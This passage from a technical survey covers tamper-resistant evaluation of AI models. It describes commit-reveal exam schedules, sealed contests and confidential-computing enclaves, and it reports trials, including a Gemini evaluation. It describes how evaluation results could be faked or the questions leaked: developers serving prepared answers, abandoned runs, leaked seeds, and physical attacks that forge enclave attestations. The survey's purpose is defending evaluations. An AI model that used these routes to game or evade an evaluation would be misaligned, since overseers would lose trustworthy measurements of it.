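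The commitment has to include the secret, or the proctor could wait for the beacon value and then choose a secret to go with it. The salt stops outsiders from finding the secret by guessing, though it adds little if the secret is already long and random. The parameters fix the rules, including which beacon value to use. If the beacon value weren't fixed in advance, a proctor could wait a minute or two and choose among dozens of values, each giving a different exam.

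After the exam, the proctor reveals the secret and the salt. A reader can then regenerate the tasks, regrade the recorded answers and recompute the decision. This takes 0.05 seconds on a laptop for a 600-task exam, because the check doesn't run the agent again. The log holds 936 bytes per exam, however long the transcripts are.

Chettupalli and Dingari tested the defence against leaks with a skill that contained a table of answers to 300 public example tasks. In the exam, Claude Haiku 5.5 solved 12 of 191 tasks with this skill and 12 without it, because the exam's tasks came from a seed that did not exist when the table was written. A skill's author could still cheat by including a copy of the generator, or a program that solves everything the generator produces. None of their automatic leak checks caught a copied generator.

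### Abandoned exams and dishonest examiners

A proctor who dislikes how an exam is going might stop it and start another. Because the log is append-only, the first commitment stays there without a result, and readers can count the exams that were started but never reported. The registry also counts each of these as an attempt when setting how much evidence the next exam must produce. These measures partly support the claim that the published result covers every attempt, but they cover only exams that went through the log. A proctor can still rehearse privately with other seeds and, if the rehearsals go badly, never open an official exam.

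A proctor who leaks the secret defeats the scheme. Once the beacon value is public, anyone who has the secret can compute the seed, generate every task and work out the answers before the first task arrives. A skill's author gains less from this than a model's developer, because the text of the skill is already frozen. A developer that answers through its own servers could return prepared answers in place of the model's, and the checks on the log order, the hashes and the recomputed score would all still pass.

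Chettupalli and Dingari state that their protocol assumes this threat won't occur. They suggest dividing the secret among several independent proctors, or letting a trusted execution environment release the seed, but analyse neither option. They also rely on the registry to choose the generator honestly, before seeing the skill. Their check can't establish that the model named in the transcript wrote the answers.

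They also reported a mistake of their own. In one of their November 2026 studies, someone started the exams before the agreed beacon value existed, and a build step run by accident then logged the proctor's secret at 16:05:45 UTC, nine seconds before drand published the value. The exams went ahead under the same commitment, and the result passed verification. The verifier did not test whether the reveal came after the exams had closed. The published description of the check does require the reveal to come after the beacon value, but that requirement would still allow a reveal in the middle of a run.

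The slip probably did no harm. Nobody could compute the seed before the beacon value appeared, a commitment logged two minutes earlier had already fixed the skills and the grader, and the log was private. If the log had been public and the model had been behind a developer's interface, the slip would have been serious, because the developer could have generated the whole exam nine seconds later. However, outsiders can't verify the dates in a private log unless its keeper also sends hashes of it to an outside witness. Chettupalli and Dingari say that their released code will block an early reveal. A verifier should also reject any record in which the secret appears before the last answer.

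### First Proof

First Proof used a much simpler schedule for its ten mathematics problems. The organisers posted them on 5 February 2026 and opened the encrypted answers eight days later. In between, anyone could try the problems with any AI system.

Abouzaid and colleagues had kept the answers out of papers, talks and the internet, so a system was very unlikely to find them online. The questions were slightly less secret because the organisers had tried them on Google's and OpenAI's models beforehand. They had switched off the use of their data for training, but knew that Google would keep it for three days and OpenAI for 30. In their paper, they call the files "encrypted" but don't name the cipher or give a hash, so readers can't tell from it whether the encryption allowed only one opening, which would have prevented the organisers from changing the answers.

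The schedule did not establish who solved a problem. Participants ran their own tests, and the organisers asked for complete transcripts but couldn't enforce this. A mathematician could have supplied the decisive idea and let the model write it up. Participants also didn't commit to a model or to a number of attempts. The organisers set no formal grading scheme, partly because a correct proof may look nothing like theirs, so mathematicians decided which solutions were right through informal discussion.

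For the second round, the organisers ran every test themselves because, according to *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), this was the only way to have "total clarity about prompts and human interaction". They tested four systems between 28 May and 1 June. Each ran on a freshly rented machine, received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to finish without further input. The organisers then replaced the systems' names with animal names and gave each of the 39 solutions to at least two expert referees. Seven of the ten problems had at least one solution that passed. The organisers describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

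Readers now have to trust First Proof instead of the participants. This is probably an improvement, because the organisers committed to publishing the code, the logs and the referees' reports, although they also accept donations from Anthropic and OpenAI, whose models they test. The problems still went to the developers' servers. In preliminary tests in April, the organisers used only models available under zero data retention, which excluded ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, but they included it in the final run. The problems were due to become public within two weeks of that run, so the developers gained little by seeing them early.

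### A sealed exam for language models

Cruz and Aji propose making this a regular event, called the LLM Olympiad. Entrants would know the rules, the input and output formats and the time limits, but not what type of task to expect. Task writers would normally be barred from entering models in the same round, and separate groups would choose the tasks, run the models and write the report. A first event might have five to ten tasks with 100 to 500 items each. Nobody has held one yet, so there is no evidence of how well the rules would work.

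In the proposed timetable, the evaluator commits first. The organisers collect and seal the tasks before issuing the call for models, which stays open for four to six weeks. This order prevents them from tailoring the tasks to the entrants. But the tasks exist for at least a month while developers can still change their models, and the proposal relies on a small committee to prevent leaks. A randomness beacon could reduce the damage from a leak. The committee would seal several times as many tasks as it needed, then use the beacon to choose among them after the models had been frozen.

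How firmly the organisers can freeze a model depends on how they receive it. If a team submits its weights, the organisers hold the files and can check that they don't change. A team with a closed model would only name a version and promise not to update it. Cruz and Aji accept that they can't tell from such a promise whether a server secretly sends requests elsewhere, and would report results from closed models separately as weaker evidence. They also suggest asking a few questions twice to catch a model that changes during the event. This might expose a clumsy substitution, but many models give different answers to the same question even when they haven't been changed.

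Each team would enter one frozen model, so teams couldn't try many versions on the sealed tasks and report the best. They could still compare any number of versions on other tests before choosing which to enter.

### DanKu, a contest on a blockchain

The idea of having a program enforce the schedule goes back to at least 2018, when Kurtulmus and Daniel described DanKu in *Trustless Machine Learning Contracts*. DanKu is a contract on the Ethereum blockchain that pays a reward for the best machine learning model. The contract is a program that holds the money until the contest ends.

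The organiser divides its data into groups of five points and submits a salted hash of each group. The contract then uses the hashes of recent blocks to assign each group to training or testing, with 80% going to training by default. The organiser reveals the training groups, and contestants train their models and submit the weights. The organiser reveals the test groups only after submissions close. The contract checks the test groups against the organiser's hashes, runs the models and pays the winner.

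Block hashes make a weak beacon because miners, who produced Ethereum's blocks, could discard a block whose hash they disliked. With 100 data points there are 20 groups, four of which form the test, so only 4,845 different tests are possible. An organiser who was also a miner could avoid an unwelcome one with a few retries. Kurtulmus and Daniel limited this by requiring the organiser to trigger the draw within five blocks of submitting the hashes. The organiser could also cancel the contract after the draw but before revealing the training data. A cancelled contract stays on the blockchain, but a new one opened from a fresh account would look unrelated to it.

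Contestants submitted their weights in the open, so a rival could copy them with small changes. If two entries were the same, DanKu paid whoever had submitted first. If contestants had submitted hashes first and weights later, rivals would have had no weights to copy until submissions closed.

The scheme was also far too expensive for large models. *Proof-of-Useful-Work as Dual-Purpose Mechanism for Blockchain and AI* (2019) put the cost of storing a kilobyte at 625,000 gas, the unit in which Ethereum charges for computation. A block was then limited to about 8 million gas, enough to store less than 13 kilobytes. The contract also had to run each model itself, on a system without ordinary decimal arithmetic. Later schemes, including Chettupalli and Dingari's, put only hashes and other short records in the log and do the computing on other machines.

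### When the evaluator refuses to reveal

A commitment doesn't force an evaluator to open it. The evaluator may choose not to because it has found an embarrassing error in its answer key or prefers to keep using the questions.

If the organiser of a DanKu contest misses the deadline to reveal the test data, contestants can have the contract score their models on the training data instead, so that somebody still gets paid. Kurtulmus and Daniel call this fallback "far from ideal", and it rewards whichever model has memorised the training data best. The organiser can also calculate both results in advance, then reveal the test data or withhold it depending on which winner it prefers.

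A benchmark usually has no prize money to withhold, so readers have to impose the penalty for not revealing. The evaluator can put a reveal date in its commitment, and readers can treat a missed date as a failed check, as the sampling protocol NoCherry does. This works only if readers also treat the score as unverified until that date. If the reveal comes a year after the score, customers and regulators may already have acted on it.

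The evaluator could instead give the opening to several outside organisations when it commits. If each had a full copy, any of them could publish it on the agreed date, but could also leak it before then. If the evaluator splits the opening so that any three of five organisations can reconstruct it, two of them acting together can't leak it or block its publication.

The developer's own commitment is harder to check, because opening it would require publishing the weights, which the developer will not do for a proprietary model. Readers can verify the questions, the draw and the marking, but they have to trust the developer's claim that the committed model gave the answers. Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs can link the answers to the committed weights without opening the commitment.

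### Using up the questions

Abouzaid and colleagues note that their published problems "cannot be reused in the future, but they can be examined by everyone". Such problems are hard to replace, since they estimate that a typical mathematician might come up with only a few a year. A generator can produce new questions with almost no effort, and revealing one seed exposes only the questions made from that seed. However, anyone who has the generator can produce unlimited practice material, so later scores may measure how well a developer has trained on that kind of task.

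Evaluators can reduce the loss with a rolling release, in which they open part of the test each round and replace those questions. Suppose the evaluator in the running example publishes the score of 82%, and a beacon then picks 100 of the 500 questions for the evaluator to open. Readers can mark the model's answers to those 100, but this only roughly checks the total score. The standard error is about 3.4 points, so the sample could easily give 77% or 87% even if the published 82% is correct.

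The check is much stronger if the evaluator commits to the model's answer and mark on every question before the beacon value appears. Readers can then test the marks directly. If 25 of the 500 are false, a random sample of 100 has only a 0.003 probability of missing them all, as in the audit of answer keys. Readers also need to know that the committed marks add up to 410. The evaluator could publish every mark, but a developer that had logged the questions would then learn which 410 of its answers were right, and so have most of the key. A zero-knowledge proof could establish the total without revealing the individual marks.

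Rolling release also makes scores harder to compare. At 100 questions a round, the test runs out after five rounds unless the evaluator writes replacements. With replacements, consecutive versions share 400 questions, and part of any change in scores will come from the 100 new ones. To measure that part, the evaluator would have to run older models on the new questions, which isn't always possible because developers sometimes withdraw old models.

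First Proof's organisers similarly planned to release two problems to the public on 17 June 2026, the solutions a week later, and several more problems over the next few weeks. Cruz and Aji likewise suggest keeping a small bank of unreleased items for future years. In both cases, no contestant has seen the later questions before they are used.

That isn't true of the 400 unopened questions in the running example. If the model ran on the developer's servers, the developer received all 500 questions in the first round. Holding back 400 hides them from everyone except the developer, which has the strongest reason to want them. Without a zero-retention agreement, the questions can stay on the developer's servers for a long time. Abouzaid and colleagues read Google's terms as allowing it to keep chats that human reviewers have looked at for up to three years. An evaluator that tests closed models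 this way should probably treat the whole test as spent after one run, regardless of how many questions it has published. Rolling release suits models that the evaluator can run on its own machines. For a closed model, the evaluator needs a way to run the test without the developer seeing the questions.

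## Scoring inside a trusted execution environment

In a trusted execution environment, or enclave, the model can answer all 500 questions without either side seeing the other's secret, as long as both trust the chip's maker.

### From the chip upwards

Most current enclaves are *confidential virtual machines*. A virtual machine is a computer simulated in software, with its own operating system, and cloud companies run many on each server. Normally the server's owner can read their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP are designed to prevent this. An older Intel design, SGX, protects a single program instead of a whole virtual machine. This leaves less software to trust, but Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found TDX considerably easier to use for complex programs.

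The protection starts with secret numbers that the manufacturer burns into each chip. As Trask and colleagues describe it, the chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

The chip creates a separate key when the enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave holds in memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. An operator who copies the memory should get only encrypted bytes.

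The enclave then starts its software in layers, first the firmware (the low-level code that starts a machine), then the core of the operating system, then the application. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control. The chip puts these hashes, called *measurements*, into an *attestation report* and signs it. Changing a single line of the operating system would change its measurement.

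An operator might also reinstall old firmware with a known flaw and pretend that it is up to date. AMD tries to prevent this by making the signing key depend on the firmware's version number. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, describe the method, which in simplified form starts from a secret root seed S_255 and computes

S_(i−1) = Hash(S_i)

for each lower number in turn. Firmware with version number v receives S_v and derives its signing key from that. Version 9 can compute S_8 and S_7, but it can't compute S_10, because nobody can run the hash function backwards. Old firmware therefore can't sign as a newer version unless someone extracts the root seed.

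### One evaluation, step by step

Trask and colleagues use a procedure similar to the one in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025). In the running example, it would go roughly like this.

1. The evaluator and developer agree on a program that will run the model and mark the answers, and on what it may output. One of them rents a machine and starts the enclave. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
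2. As it starts, the enclave creates a new pair of keys. It includes the public key in its attestation report and keeps the private key in its protected memory.
3. Each party sends the enclave a *nonce*, a random value used only once, and receives a signed report containing it.
4. Each party checks that the signature leads back to the chip vendor's certificate, that the nonce is its own, and that the measurements match the agreed software.
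5. The evaluator encrypts the questions and answer key so that only the enclave can read them. The developer does the same with the weights.
6. The enclave decrypts both, runs the model, marks the answers and outputs 410 out of 500.
7. It also signs a record linking the hashes of the model, the test and the program to that result. The parties publish the record in a transparency log and shut the enclave down.

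The signature check prevents an operator from imitating an enclave in ordinary software, and the nonce prevents it from replaying an old report. Checking the measurements rules out a genuine enclave running a program that sends the questions to the developer. The report also has to include the enclave's public key. Otherwise the operator could show everyone a genuine report with its own public key and decrypt whatever they sent.

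Public-key encryption is too slow for hundreds of gigabytes of weights, so Schnabl and colleagues use it only to agree on a shared key k. The developer encrypts the weights with k, and the enclave uses its private key to recover k.

A reader takes no part in steps 3 to 5 and can rely only on the signed record. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, designs such a record for agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. It links the model's output to a hash of the submitted application and a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model received. A benchmark record could include both kinds of hash, since reformatting the questions can change the score. According to Bicakci, attestation can show which model and scoring rules processed which text, but not whether the resulting score was fair.

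### Reproducible builds

A measurement alone shows only that the enclave is running some fixed piece of software. To identify that software, a reader has to link this hash to source code that people can inspect.

*Reproducible builds* connect the source code to the measurement in the report. The developers publish the source and set up the build process so that it always produces exactly the same file, which takes some work because build tools often insert details such as the date. Anyone can then rebuild the software and compare its hash with the measurement. Readers who can't do this can rely on others, and Trask and colleagues point out that one honest rebuilder who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution. They couldn't make the builds in their own test fully reproducible, because Google's builds of the enclave's operating system use private signing keys that outsiders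 don't have.

Someone still has to read the source code and confirm that it gives nobody unauthorized access. For example, many cloud companies manage their machines with Kubernetes. Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command session inside a confidential virtual machine and act as its most privileged user. If the agreed software allows such sessions, the administrator may be able to read the questions even though the attestation is valid. Their system releases decryption keys only to an application that has passed its own attestation, and stops the operating system from copying the application's memory.

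### Adding a graphics processor

Large language models usually run on graphics processors (GPUs), which do far more arithmetic per second than ordinary processors. NVIDIA's H100 and several later GPUs have a confidential mode that extends the enclave to the GPU.

Each of these GPUs contains its own identity key. When the GPU starts, it creates an attestation key and signs it with the identity key. Software in the enclave sends the GPU a nonce, receives a signed report on its firmware, and compares the report with NVIDIA's published reference values. It also checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked the certificates. The enclave and the GPU then agree on a shared key and encrypt the data that passes between them. In servers with several GPUs, newer models also encrypt the links between the GPUs.

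Schambach and colleagues attested the processor and GPU together in about 1.2 seconds. They ran all the services on one machine and skipped some checks that the software didn't yet support for their hardware. Attestation might therefore take slightly longer in a real evaluation, but the delay is trivial for a test that runs once.

Estimates of how much the protection slows the model down vary widely. Chrapek and colleagues measured small slowdowns on an H100, while Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) found larger ones on the same type of GPU in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*. Schambach and colleagues tested the later H200. Asad and Grunseid (2026) tested the newer B200 in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, which has the only figures here for several GPUs.

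| Source | GPUs | Model size (parameters) | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7 billion | 4–8% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1 H100 | 7 billion; 30 billion | 15%; 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | 1 H200 | 8 billion | 63% for single requests, 35% for batches of 64 |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, standard software | 8 billion | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 1 B200, modified software | 72 billion | About 1% in most tests |
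| Asad and Grunseid | 4 B200s | 229 billion | 1.5% |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200s | 229 billion | About 3%, or 14% with short outputs |

Wang and colleagues report losses of 17.7% and 21.1%, measured relative to the slower, protected speed. The table shows smaller losses because they are measured relative to the unprotected speed.

Software seems to explain much of the variation. According to Asad and Grunseid, each command to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode. A widely used program for running models sent about 185 commands for every step of text generation, so the delay was

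185 × 12 microseconds ≈ 2.2 milliseconds

In that test, an unprotected step took about 4.5 milliseconds, so protection added roughly 50%. Bundling the commands removes most of the delay. Handling many requests at once also helps, because each step then does more work for the same fixed delay. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Their lowest figures come from carefully tuned systems, so an evaluator using standard software should expect a larger slowdown.

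With several GPUs, encrypting the traffic between them becomes the main source of slowdown. The effect is greatest while the model is processing the question, so it matters less when the answer is long. In Asad and Grunseid's eight-GPU test, the slowdown was 14% with outputs of 256 tokens (fragments of words) and about 1% with outputs of 2,048. It would be larger for a model that answers a multiple-choice question with one letter than for one that reasons at length first.

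Loading a model is also slower. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) simulated a service that keeps switching models and found 45–70% higher throughput without protection, mainly because protection requires encrypting and decrypting the weights every time a model is loaded. But a benchmark run loads its model only once. Even at 3.5 gigabytes per second, the slowest loading rate that Asad and Grunseid report, 200 gigabytes of weights would take about a minute.

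A 500-question test would still be practical with any of these slowdowns. With the largest one in the table, a one-hour run would take a little under three hours.

Model size is more likely to be a problem. Eight B200s have nearly 1.5 terabytes of memory between them, enough for roughly a trillion parameters at one byte each. A larger model may need several servers. In confidential mode, data sent between servers has to pass through the CPUs at both ends, with extra encryption, because the GPUs can't send it directly to a network card. Asad and Grunseid did not measure how much this would slow a model down, and Trask and colleagues leave evaluations on many servers for future work.

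### When each side also hides its code

The setup described so far assumes that both parties can read the whole program before sending in their secrets. But the code that runs a proprietary model may reveal how the model works, and an evaluator may want to hide its grading method. If either party hides its code, the other can't safely approve the program.

Trask and colleagues suggest letting each party redact the sensitive parts of its code. The enclave then checks that the redacted parts call only operations on an approved list. The list could include matrix multiplication in PyTorch, an open-source library for neural networks, but not opening a network connection or writing data where other software might send it out. The individual operations are public, and the developer's secret is how it combines them. The evaluator can therefore learn, without finding out what the hidden code does,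 that it cannot send out the questions.

The checker is another piece of software to trust. The approved list restricts where data can go but places few limits on what the hidden code computes. A developer could use only approved arithmetic to look up stored answers to questions that leaked earlier. In their test, Trask and colleagues couldn't apply the list to all of Gemini's code, because replacing Google's proprietary operations would have taken too much work.

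The output must also be limited. A whole-number score from 0 to 500 can carry at most log2(501), or about 9 bits, too few to help anyone steal a model. If the evaluator received 500 long text outputs instead, its hidden grading code could fill them with pieces of the model's weights. Schnabl and colleagues release only a single combined result. An evaluator that wants to study the individual answers will probably have to let the developer read the code that produces them.

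### Matching the test to a published commitment

An enclave can check a commitment without making its contents public. The evaluator in the running example has already published C = SHA-256(s || F), where F is the file containing the test and s is the secret salt. The evaluator now encrypts F and s and sends them to the enclave. The agreed program recomputes the hash and stops if it differs from C. Otherwise, the program runs the test and includes C in the signed record.

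The developer's commitment to its weights works the same way. Schnabl and colleagues include a similar check for people who use a model after its audit. The enclave hashes the weights the developer loads and stops if they aren't the ones in the audit record.

A reader only has to compare the values in the record with those the parties published earlier. The evaluator can no longer show an auditor one test and run the model on another, because both the audit and the run now refer to C. Readers can also check the developer's commitment without seeing the weights. If C is the root of a Merkle tree, the program rebuilds the tree from all 500 items. If the evaluation uses a randomness beacon to choose questions, the program can draw them itself.

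The signed record doesn't show how many runs there were. The party hosting the enclave might switch it off when a run goes badly, or the two parties might agree to publish only the best of several records. To make discarded runs harder to hide, the parties could log the start of each run, as Chettupalli and Dingari do for their exams, and have the program wait for the log's signed receipt before decrypting anything.

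### Whom the parties still have to trust

The *trusted computing base* is everything that must work correctly for the enclave's guarantees to hold. It includes the chip, the firmware, the operating system, the GPU's driver and the agreed program. A serious flaw in any of them could expose the secrets or change the score.

Both parties must trust the chip vendor to keep its certification keys safe and design the hardware correctly. *Trusted-Execution Environment (TEE) for Solving the Replication Crisis in Academia* (2026) lists Intel's supply chain and firmware as the ultimate basis of trust in TDX, and AMD's secure processor and key distribution as the basis for SEV-SNP. If the parties use a confidential GPU, they must also trust NVIDIA.

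Outsiders can't rebuild the lowest layers of firmware because much of the source is closed. Trask and colleagues mention two safeguards. The version number affects the signing key, so the parties can refuse firmware that is too old. The firmware is also the same for every customer, so the operator can't slip a special version to one victim. Neither safeguard helps if the vendor's standard firmware has an undiscovered flaw.

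The parties must also assume that the chip vendor and the machine's operator won't collude. The operator controls the server but needs the vendor to certify a fake chip. Together they could produce a convincing report from a machine with no protection.

This assumption is easier to accept when the operator only rents out servers and would gain little from 500 benchmark questions. But when Google tests a Gemini model on its own cloud, the company that could benefit from the questions also controls the data center.

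Such a developer may also control the attestation process. In that test, Google's services signed and verified the attestation report, and Trask and colleagues acknowledge that this requires more trust in Google. An evaluator would be safer if it could get the chip vendor's original report and verify it independently. It could also insist on another company's cloud, but the developer would then have to keep its weights in a building it doesn't control.

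### Attacks on the hardware

Control of the building became more important in autumn 2025, when researchers published three inexpensive physical attacks on enclaves.

The equipment for the Battering RAM attack cost less than 50 euros. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where some of the researchers work, says the attack affects Intel and AMD servers and needs only limited access to the motherboard, which maintenance staff might have. The Hacker News (2025) reports that an attacker can read and write protected memory on Intel machines and insert a backdoor into a protected virtual machine on AMD ones.

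WireTap was published on the same day, 30 September. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, the attack needed less than $1,000 of equipment and under 45 minutes. The researchers obtained a key that let them forge SGX attestations, and Intel's verification software accepted the forgeries.

A month later, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, extended this kind of attack to newer servers with DDR5 memory. They again spent less than $1,000, and took an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's system rated as fully up to date, which let them forge reports for TDX. They also ran programs with no protection and still passed NVIDIA's attestation check by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, notes that the attacker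 must also compromise the server's operating system. This requirement would stop a visitor to the data centre but not the company that runs it.

*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces Battering RAM and TEE.fail to the same design choice. Under a given key, current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way, which gives an attacker patterns to exploit. Intel's older SGX for personal computers avoided this, but Chuang and colleagues note that it could protect only 512 megabytes, while the server version can protect a terabyte.

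Existing chips have no complete fix. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that a software update can't change how the chips encrypt memory, and SecurityWeek reports that the Battering RAM researchers also ruled out a patch. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that its products aren't meant to resist such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no mitigations. In response to Battering RAM, Intel said an encryption feature in some of its processors can provide extra protection, and it urged customers to secure their machines physically.

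The vendors expect the operator to keep attackers away from the hardware, but many customers use enclaves because they don't want to trust the operator. Chuang and colleagues describe this mismatch, and it applies fully to an evaluator whose questions are in the developer's data centre.

Some users of enclaves now check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors known to be in secure buildings. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines. These measures would help against a stranger who buys a server and tampers with it at home, but they wouldn't help an evaluator against a dishonest developer that owns the data centre unless someone independent also supervised the building.

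In 2026, Shen and Qin published another attack, which uses only software to extract the root seed, S_255, from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the server, which a cloud operator has. With the seed, the attacker can compute the signing key for every firmware version, so refusing old versions no longer helps. AMD replied that it saw no need for action, because the attack depends on a flaw it had already disclosed. The sensible response for an evaluator or developer is to refuse all reports from Milan processors. AMD has fixed several other recent software flaws, including StackWarp, by releasing updates with higher version numbers.

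### Forged attestations and leaked memory

A leak of the enclave's memory mainly harms secrecy. If someone reads the memory during an otherwise honest run, the 82% score is still correct, but the evaluator's questions or the developer's weights are exposed and can't be made secret again. The damage is smaller if the questions came from a generator and the evaluator planned to use them only once.

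Someone with a stolen attestation key could forge a score by signing a record that the committed model got 480 questions right when it never ran. The record would pass all of a reader's checks, and this could happen even if the test and the model stayed secret. Once researchers show that a type of chip is vulnerable, readers also have reason to doubt its older records, since an attacker may have found the flaw earlier. A doubtful score can be checked again on different hardware, though.

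The two problems often lead to each other. An evaluator that accepts a forged report in step 4 will send its questions to an unprotected machine. TEE.fail obtained an attestation key, which can sign forged reports, by observing an enclave's memory traffic. An attacker who can write to memory, as in Battering RAM, could also change the answers during a genuine run.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an evaluation on enclaves from several vendors. This makes the score harder to forge but the questions and weights easier to steal, because a single broken enclave is enough to expose them. Suppose two vendors' enclaves each have an independent 10% chance of being broken. If a reader demands matching records from both, the chance that an attacker can forge the result falls from 10% to 1%, but the chance of a leak rises from 10% to 19%.

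## Enclave evaluations carried out so far

Organisations have run only a handful of AI evaluations inside enclaves, and most of them used a model or a test that was already public. The closest match to the running example is a pair of evaluations that Google DeepMind announced in August 2026, in which two outside evaluators put secret prompts to a proprietary Gemini model.

| Trial | Model | Test material | Hardware | Published results |
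|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, 2024 | GPT-2, public | Five rows of a public dataset | AMD SEV-SNP and H100 | Time taken |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama-3.1-8B, public | Three public benchmarks | Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, no GPU | Scores, speed and cost |
| Pour Demain and Tinfoil, 2026 | GLM-5.1 | Speed test | Eight H200s | Slowdown |
| MedPerf, 2026 | Medical imaging models | Private brain scans | Intel TDX and H100s | Accuracy at two hospitals |
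| Google DeepMind with AVERI and with Singapore's AI Safety Institute, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, secret | Two sets of secret prompts | Intel TDX and one H100 (AVERI's run) | No scores |

### A rehearsal with public data

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software, ran the 2024 trial with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues write in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that they knew of no earlier test of H100 enclaves between two organisations. The trial used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of the institute's confidential questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud.

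The team used OpenMined's program PySyft to test whether two organisations could agree on a computation. Each organisation ran its own PySyft server, which held its private file and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the evaluation code using the mock files, then submitted it with rules on what it could read, when it could run and who would receive the output. Both organisations reviewed and signed the code before their servers sent the real files to the enclave. The research group EleutherAI had earlier demonstrated a similar procedure for searching a model's training data for hazardous biology.

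Writing, approving and running the computation took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on a call. Moving the files, running the model and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. The team reported no score, and a score on five rows would have meant little.

Both sides still had to trust AMD and NVIDIA as the chipmakers. They also relied on Microsoft and NVIDIA to check the attestation reports, although they could have done this themselves. The researcher could see the model's whole architecture, which didn't matter for GPT-2 but would have for one of Anthropic's own models. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the rehearsal didn't reach the main goal of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

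### Attestable Audits

Schnabl and colleagues at the University of Cambridge built a prototype that produces a public record of a benchmark run. Their protocol has three stages, and the first is optional. If the model is too large for the enclave that will run the test, the developer can have another enclave compress it by storing each weight in fewer bits. That enclave signs the hashes of the original and compressed models so others can check that the compressed model came from the original.

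In the second stage, the enclave runs the test and signs a record, which in simplified form is

A = Sign(software measurements, Hash(M_q), Hash(AC + AD), R)

Here M_q is the compressed model, AC the audit code, AD the audit data and R the combined result. The record goes into a transparency log. The signature must cover R, or an operator could publish a different score next to a genuine signature. The paper's pseudocode leaves R out at this point. This is probably a mistake, because the text describes the record as binding the result.

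The third stage is for people who use the model later. A new enclave first checks the model's hash against the logged audit record, because a developer could otherwise submit one model for testing and serve its customers another. The enclave then answers the user's encrypted prompt and signs the model's hash, the prompt, the answer and R together. A user who gets a dangerous answer can take this signed record to a regulator as evidence that the audit missed something.

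The link is weaker if the enclave tested the compressed model and customers use the original. Measurements by Schnabl and colleagues show that the two can score differently, though they suggest treating the compressed model's result as a valid approximation. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, compressed to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks covering multiple-choice questions, summaries and toxic replies. The table gives their results for MMLU, the multiple-choice benchmark.

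| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| No enclave, 4 cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores, same hourly price as the enclave | 3.54 | $3.01 | 48.6% |
| GPU, uncompressed model | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

The enclave itself doesn't seem to affect accuracy. With 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the first three scores are consistent with one another. The GPU run used a different weight precision and context length. Unreadable replies may also explain part of the gap, since excluding them raises the enclave's score to 57.4%.

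The paper's introduction puts the cost of the prototype at 2.2 times that of CPU inference and 21.7 times that of GPU inference. The second figure is too low for the enclave, because it compares an ordinary CPU with the GPU:

$2.61 / $0.12 ≈ 21.7

The enclave costs another 2.2 times as much as the ordinary CPU, which makes it about 48 times as expensive as the GPU:

$5.80 / $0.12 ≈ 48

Most of the factor of 2.2 comes from having to rent a machine twice as large, because the enclave can use only some of its cores. On the same number of cores, the enclave was only 10% slower.

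Testing a model this small is cheap even at 48 times the cost. If it wrote 1,000 tokens for each of the running example's 500 questions, the enclave would need about three days and $29, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. Speed and memory are bigger problems, since a much larger model would be far too slow on a CPU or wouldn't fit in memory. Schnabl and colleagues expected an enclave with a GPU to cost perhaps five times as much as ordinary GPU inference. Other teams have since measured much smaller slowdowns than that on confidential GPUs.

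The prototype also concentrates trust in one company. Amazon both designs the Nitro system and runs the cloud, so users can't rely on the hardware vendor being independent of the operator. This mattered little for a public model and public benchmarks, but it would matter to an evaluator if Amazon had a reason to want their test. The protocol should also work on Intel and AMD enclaves, although the team didn't build those versions.

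### The Gemini evaluations

Trask and colleagues describe the first evaluation they know of in which an enclave protected both one organisation's proprietary model and another's closed benchmark. The model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, is small enough to run on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory, so their term "frontier class" is generous.

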